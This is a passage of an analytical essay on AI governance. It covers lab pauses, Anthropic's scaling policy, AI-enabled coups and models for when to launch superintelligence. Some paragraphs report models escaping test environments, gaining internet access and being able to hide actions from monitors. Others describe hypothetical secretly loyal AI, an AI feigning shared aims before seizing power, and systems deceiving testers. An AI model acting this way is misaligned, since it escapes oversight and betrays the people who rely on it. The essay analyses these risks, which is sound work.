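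Slowing down between generations of AI models would give people time to look for flaws. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If a new generation came every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about an eighth, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about half to three-quarters. Two weeks is enough time to run many tests but may be too short to understand a strange result.

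The gradual approach is most convincing for tools that people can test independently, and these tools could help states and companies handle AI better. But eventually somebody would still have to judge whether a system was safe when it was cleverer than the people and machines checking it. Better institutions would be more likely to delay if they couldn't tell.

### Whether building one safe machine takes less cooperation

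Institutions would need to succeed only once to build a lasting protector, but they would need to succeed repeatedly to keep humanity safe without one. If humanity faced 20 separate dangers and institutions had a 90% chance of containing each one, it would have about a 12% chance of surviving them all. A single project with a 50% chance of ending all 20 dangers would give humanity better odds.

But the project also needs everyone else to hold back until it succeeds. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of not releasing an unsafe superintelligence before then, the chance that all five hold back is only about 33%. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on whether companies can restrain one another without a treaty.

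Amodei thinks distrusted institutions can build friendly AI, up to a point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company raises standards for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and it competes for staff who care about safety. When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

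Some independent evidence supports this. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks. However, copying a document is easy. A better test of restraint is whether companies keep their promises when they could lose their lead by doing so.

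### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of danger. In version 3.0, it replaced this promise with a list of things it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone.

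Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But they accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

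Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. This resembles the race model, in which a leader gives up safety when its lead is small. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct for a single company, but if every company reasons the same way, none will be the first to stop.

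Dropping a promise to pause is different from refusing to pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it remains free to stop development whenever it thinks that appropriate. But the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping, so rivals can't rely on it as they could on a promise.

### Pauses in 2026

Developers paused training several times in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI again paused training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

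OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later disclosed that they had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

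Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of foresight, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes took a lot of work, but they also show that Anthropic's systems had many security issues even after it had been building these models for years.

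If a rival were three months behind Anthropic, two six-week delays would use up Anthropic's lead. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a company worried only about China could delay that long several times and stay ahead.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but one day's trading is weak evidence that investors don't always punish caution. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, which could also have attracted buyers. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and nobody knows how its shareholders would react to a year's delay.

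Amodei himself doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks of new models, including those they use only internally, and to submit them to independent testing. The law would let regulators block models with unacceptable risks. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In the race model's terms, he has high enmity towards some possible winners, which is probably not unusual among developers.

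A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. Some critics argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Amodei accepts that leading the race speeds it up, but believes that Anthropic's influence on other companies justifies this. Nobody can tell from the record whether he is right, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it.

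### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals would find it easier to trust one another's precautions if outsiders could see them. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly an employee's access. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match this. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Embedded evaluators could notice things that a company leaves out of its published reports, deliberately or not. They could also make a race safer by confirming that a competitor is taking precautions without revealing how advanced its next model is. But their value depends on who acts on their findings. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, external reviewers may publish criticism of its risk reports, but the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable.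 If those two rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

Companies can also meet safety goals that they set themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways round the company's protections against biological weapons. Anthropic judged the system complete in October, almost three months early, but it had set the goal and assessed the work itself.

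The events of 2026 therefore give some support to the view that building AI safely needs less cooperation than a treaty between rivals. Companies voluntarily gave up time and probably money. But they did so for weeks at a time, while Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe might take decades. The companies have also made few promises that would bind them if a rival were about to overtake them, when restraint would matter most.

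### Whom the AI would serve

A company could solve all the technical problems and still build an AI that serves the wrong people. An AI aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its operator wants is good for humanity only if the operator wants good things. People who distrust institutions have particular reason to doubt that it does.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with AI systems loyal only to him. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The manufacturers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, even though nobody was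 planning a coup when the country bought them.

A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could also order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the company could eventually sell one of them to the army. The army would test the system first, but the company might be so far ahead technically that the testers couldn't detect the loyalty.

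A third danger is that a few people might have exclusive use of the most powerful AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Someone who controlled those copies could have them design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military robots. That person might not need many weapons, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

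Forethought thinks that precautions could make the danger very low. Independent groups could examine AI systems for secret loyalties, and governments could buy military AI from several companies so that no single person controlled enough of it to stage a coup. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also include limits on what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with advanced AI. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation alone, but it does plan to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff.

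Some of these precautions conflict with the plan for one careful team. Forethought wants developers to share their most powerful AI with several independent groups so that nobody has exclusive use of it. A team planning a pivotal act would need exclusive use, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that team from one planning a coup. But each additional group with powerful AI could misuse it or lose control of it. Forethought accepts that governments might have to concentrate development in one project to reduce other risks, but wants them to protect that project against coups first.

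Alexander thinks people worry too much about who controls the AI. If an aligned superintelligence made everyone immensely rich, a ruler would have little reason to mistreat anyone. He suggests that Xi Jinping imprisoned Uyghurs because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with such an AI. He believes any leader who wasn't a sadist could let people enjoy a technological utopia, and that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough to do so. He therefore doesn't think it is worth risking human survival to make sure a preferred leader controls the AI.

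He is right that survival has to count for a great deal. If racing to beat a rival raised the chance of extinction by five percentage points, it would reduce existential risk only if it lowered the chance of an inescapable tyranny by more than five points. But he seems too confident in rulers. Some persecute people for religious or ideological reasons that wealth wouldn't remove. A coup also favours people unusually eager for power, so whoever ended up in control might be much worse than an average leader.

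A human coup could also end with an AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, points out that coup leaders would have to give AI a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI was only pretending to share their aims, it could take power once the coup had succeeded.

Forethought hopes that powerful people will support precautions because none of them yet knows who would benefit from a coup. Executives who may lose the race have a reason to want limits on the winner, but they will have less reason once they are clearly ahead. The leading companies are more likely to cut corners on safety while the race is close, but that is also a better time to agree on limits than after one of them has pulled away.

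## When the risk of building superintelligence is worth taking

Even a careful project with no rivals would have to decide when to switch its superintelligence on. Waiting gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that a friendly superintelligence could remove. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought the total risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

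### Which technology comes first

Bostrom argued that the order of inventions matters. He expected people to build superintelligence eventually if it is possible, so they would have to face its risk at some point. If it came first and went well, it could protect them from later inventions such as advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use for war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive the risks of both.

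Suppose that nanotechnology carries a one-off 5% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence carries a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. If the extra years of safety research cut its risk from 10% to 4%, facing nanotechnology first would give a 91.2% chance of survival, slightly better than building superintelligence first. Waiting is the safer choice if the research cuts the AI risk below about 5.3%.

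By the time he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was less keen on speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, reports that he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable, in large part because he considered the background risk of waiting low compared with the transition risk from AI. He also recommended "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments could hold back nanotechnology for twenty years, superintelligence could still come first, after twenty more years of safety research. But they would then have to restrain several technologies at once, which is harder than restraining AI alone.

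### A model of when to launch

The same trade-off can be worked out for every possible launch date. Binder published a model of it in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as minimalist. It makes four assumptions:

- Other existential catastrophes happen at a constant rate of *L* a year, so humanity's chance of getting through *T* years is e^(−*LT*).
- A superintelligence launched after *T* years destroys humanity with probability *p*(*T*), which safety research reduces at a proportional rate of *m* a year.
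- If the launch succeeds, the superintelligence removes all other existential risk.
- The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching that safe state.

The chance of success is therefore

*S*(*T*) = e^(−*LT*) × [1 − *p*(*T*)].

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk from AI at a rate of *mp* a year. It costs *L*(1 − *p*) a year, because a background catastrophe destroys a good future only if the launch would have worked. People should therefore keep waiting while *mp* is larger than *L*(1 − *p*), and launch when the two are equal, which happens at

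*p* = *L*/(*L* + *m*).

Suppose the AI risk starts at 10% and falls at 10% a year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the AI risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. That takes about 23 years, and their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 97%, compared with 90% if they launch now. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should launch when the AI risk reaches 9.1%, after about one year. Their chance of survival is then 90.05%, barely higher than if they launch now.

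The starting risk does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the risk at which people should stop waiting. A more dangerous AI does mean a longer wait. At these rates, doubling the starting risk from 10% to 20% adds about seven years.

The decision to launch depends most on how fast safety research reduces the AI risk, compared with the size of the background risk. If the AI risk fell by only 1% a year, even a background risk of 0.1% a year would justify launching at an AI risk of 9.1%. If two people agree about today's AI risk, the one who thinks safety research is nearly hopeless can therefore recommend an earlier launch than the one who thinks it is going well.

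### How large the other risks are

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* to compare the danger from AI with the danger of waiting. Ord gave these chances of an existential catastrophe within a century:

| Source | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
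| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

Without AI, Ord's total of 1 in 6 falls to 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or about 7.4% a century, if the risks are independent. That is roughly 0.08% a year. (Combining the separate estimates gives slightly more, about 8.7%, because Ord's figures are rounded.)

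Other estimates of the background risk lead to very different decisions. The EA Forum post *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses 2% a year for existential risks other than AI. A commenter objects that this is far too high, and it would make a catastrophe about 87% likely within a century even if nobody built advanced AI. At the other extreme, McAleese puts the total risk from existing dangers, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, at only about 0.003% a year.

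With the same starting AI risk of 10%, falling at 10% a year, these figures give:

| Background risk per year | Launch once AI risk is at most | Wait | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 58 years | 99.8% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 25 years | 97% |
| 1% | 9% | 1 year | 90% |
| 2% | 17% | None | 90% |

Ord's 10% estimate is probably too low for a superintelligence launched today. It covers a whole century, during which people may not build superintelligence, and Ord expected them to work hard on making it safe. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 41 years, using Ord's figure for background risk.

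McAleese expects steadier progress, with each year of safety research removing about one percentage point of risk until the problem is solved after roughly fifty years. Delaying a year would then remove about 300 times as much risk as existing dangers add in that time. He says humanity could wait a thousand years without much harm from those dangers, though their risk would add up to about 3% over that period.

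He thinks hurrying would make sense only if each year without superintelligence added more than about 1% existential risk. On his own figures, the threshold should start at 2%, because if a launch today had a 50% chance of failing, a background catastrophe would take away only a 50% chance of success.

McAleese makes clear that both of his figures for AI are guesses. Four years later, nobody can tell whether the risk has fallen at all, let alone by four points.

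Most of the background risk in Ord's estimates comes from technologies that are not yet fully developed, and an annual average can be misleading for such risks. If cheap tools for making pandemics were likely to spread next year, the average over a century would be little help in deciding whether to launch AI this year. McAleese sees this as the strongest argument for speed, but he thinks rushing might gain nothing because it would also leave less time for work on AI safety.

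Some people also see economic growth as a reason to hurry. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the risk in the short run. In a later version, he and the economist Philip Trammell add that faster progress reduces the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. For example, a risk of 0.4% a year for a century adds up to about 33%. If growth were twice as fast and raised the annual risk to 0.6%, humanity would get through the same technological progress in fifty years, with a total risk of about 26%. But if it raised the annual risk to 1%, the total would be about 40%.

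This is a better argument for faster growth in general than for building superintelligence early. Getting through a dangerous period sooner reduces background risk, but it doesn't reduce the one-time risk of the transition to superintelligence. It may increase that risk if safety research needs time more than money.

### What would change the answer

If superintelligence would remove only half of the background risk, there is less reason to hurry. The other half threatens people whether or not they launch, so the formula should include only the part that AI would remove. The best wait then rises from 23 years to 30 if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and from one year to more than seven if it is 1%. People who doubt that superintelligence would bring lasting security therefore have a reason to wait longer.

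Safety research might also stall. Suppose it brings the risk from 10% down to 6% in five years and then makes no more progress. Waiting longer would only add background risk, so under the model, the best choice is to launch at 6%. But researchers would not know whether the stall was permanent, and they could not undo a launch if a discovery came later. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten more years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. That wait is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance of a discovery that cuts the AI risk from 6% to 3%.

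If the stall were permanent, launching would be worthwhile under the model even at a 90% risk. A constant background risk must eventually destroy humanity, so a 10% chance of lasting safety is better than none. The model's objective is flawed because it gives no value to the time before a catastrophe. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about a thousand years without superintelligence, and most people would not risk those years for a 10% chance of lasting safety. Humanity might also find another way to make itself safe in that time.

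A delay could be dangerous too. Bostrom fears that states might accuse one another of breaking an agreement to pause, or move the work into secret military programmes. McAleese adds that even a war that humanity survived could ruin the cooperation needed to build AI safely. If a pause raised the background risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, a 23-year wait would leave humanity with about an 88% chance of survival, which is worse than launching at once. At that level of risk, the best wait would be about seven years, with a 92% chance of survival. However, a race could also cause wars, so only the extra danger from pausing counts against a pause. All of this depends on people agreeing to pause in the first place.

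Both writers also worry about a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while AI development is paused. When the pause ended, many more teams could afford to build a superintelligence, and progress could be explosively fast. In the original example, ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 3.7%. The overhang would have to add more than five percentage points to make the delay worse than an immediate launch. That could happen if the overhang let careless teams start building superintelligence too, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts chips and research as well as training.

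The decision-maker may also care about something other than humanity's survival. A government that saw a 1% annual chance of its own destruction might launch at an AI risk of 9.1%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Better safety methods could then make such a government launch sooner. Suppose the AI risk is 12% and a discovery cuts it to 8%. The government would launch immediately instead of waiting nearly three years for the risk to fall to 9.1%. Humanity is still slightly better off with the discovery, unless somebody would have used those three years to stop the launch.

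### Forty years of life or 1,400

Individuals face a much higher background risk than humanity does, because they age. Someone who can expect to live another forty years has very roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about thirty times Ord's background figure for humanity. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they live.

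He assumes that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If AI kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it gives people an average of 1,400(1 − *x*) years, compared with forty years if nobody ever launches it. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if *x* is below about 97%.

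This result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only twenty years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also compares launching now only with never launching, although people could wait and launch later. His next model includes that option, and the table shows how long existing people should wait under it.

| AI risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
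| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

The best wait before building superintelligence is short when safety research is very fast, because the research is soon finished. It can also be short when the research is very slow, because people would die of old age before the research made much difference.

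If AI risk is again 10% and falls at 10% a year, a year's delay removes about one percentage point of that risk. Against that gain, the delay takes about 2.2 points off the average living person's chance of reaching the long life, but only about 0.07 points off humanity's chance of survival. Existing people who care only about their own lives should therefore want an immediate launch, while someone trying to protect humanity should want to wait about 25 years, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

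Living people would disagree among themselves too. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years left to live should accept an AI risk of about 65%, and someone with seventy years left should accept about 11%, given the same rate of safety progress. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

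Progress in medicine could reduce the conflict. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medical research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might lose less by waiting fifty years for AI than they would now lose by waiting ten. Anyone who wants a long delay for humanity's sake therefore has a reason to support research on ageing.

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before putting it into full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. A six-month pause would cut a 10% risk to about 3% if the risk fell at 90% a year, but only to 9.5% if it fell at 10% a year.

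The case for pausing late would also apply to existential risk, but it rests on an assumption about research that nobody has been able to do. The system might deceive its testers, and rivals might be too close behind for its makers to pause. Bostrom himself notes that the current leaders are ahead by only a few months, and that AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people design biological weapons.

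### Häggström's objections

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. In a 2003 article, he had argued that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a note at the top of the paper's online version, he explains that he originally meant to analyse existential risk too, but set it aside because the text was already so long. He adds that this future work "might never get done".

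The 97% figure therefore doesn't measure whether an early launch would bring humanity closer to existential security. It leaves out everyone who might live in the future, so human extinction counts as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of extinction to stand more generally for the share of people who die. Most people would surely refuse to switch on a machine that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each, but on this reading the calculation would favor doing so, because the average is 56 years.

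In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström (2026) calls the conclusion of Bostrom's paper reckless. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences on AI, objects to leaving out future generations when decisions about superintelligence may be close. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but Häggström doesn't accept such disclaimers as an excuse. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postponing the one that counts future generations, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

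Bostrom can reasonably work out what one moral view implies without endorsing it, and he states this restriction in the paper's subtitle. But Häggström is right to worry about how people will use the result. In his summary, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. That condition is fatal only to individuals, since humanity has survived for 300,000 years although every person dies.

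Häggström also thinks the paper ignores what people want. He expects that an average person offered a life of a thousand years would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He has no survey to support this, and people's first answers to strange gambles are often unreliable. But someone who refused and cared only about his own life would have to value the 1,360 extra years in Bostrom's example at barely 1% of the forty he already expects. It seems more likely that people who refused would also care about other things, such as their children or the survival of humanity. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but thinks that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels out old people's concern for their grandchildren, which doesn't account for grandchildren who have not been born.

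Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and launching a superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If the majority refused, the elderly and the seriously ill could object that it was making them wait for a cure they would not live to see. Future generations have the most to lose from extinction but could not vote.
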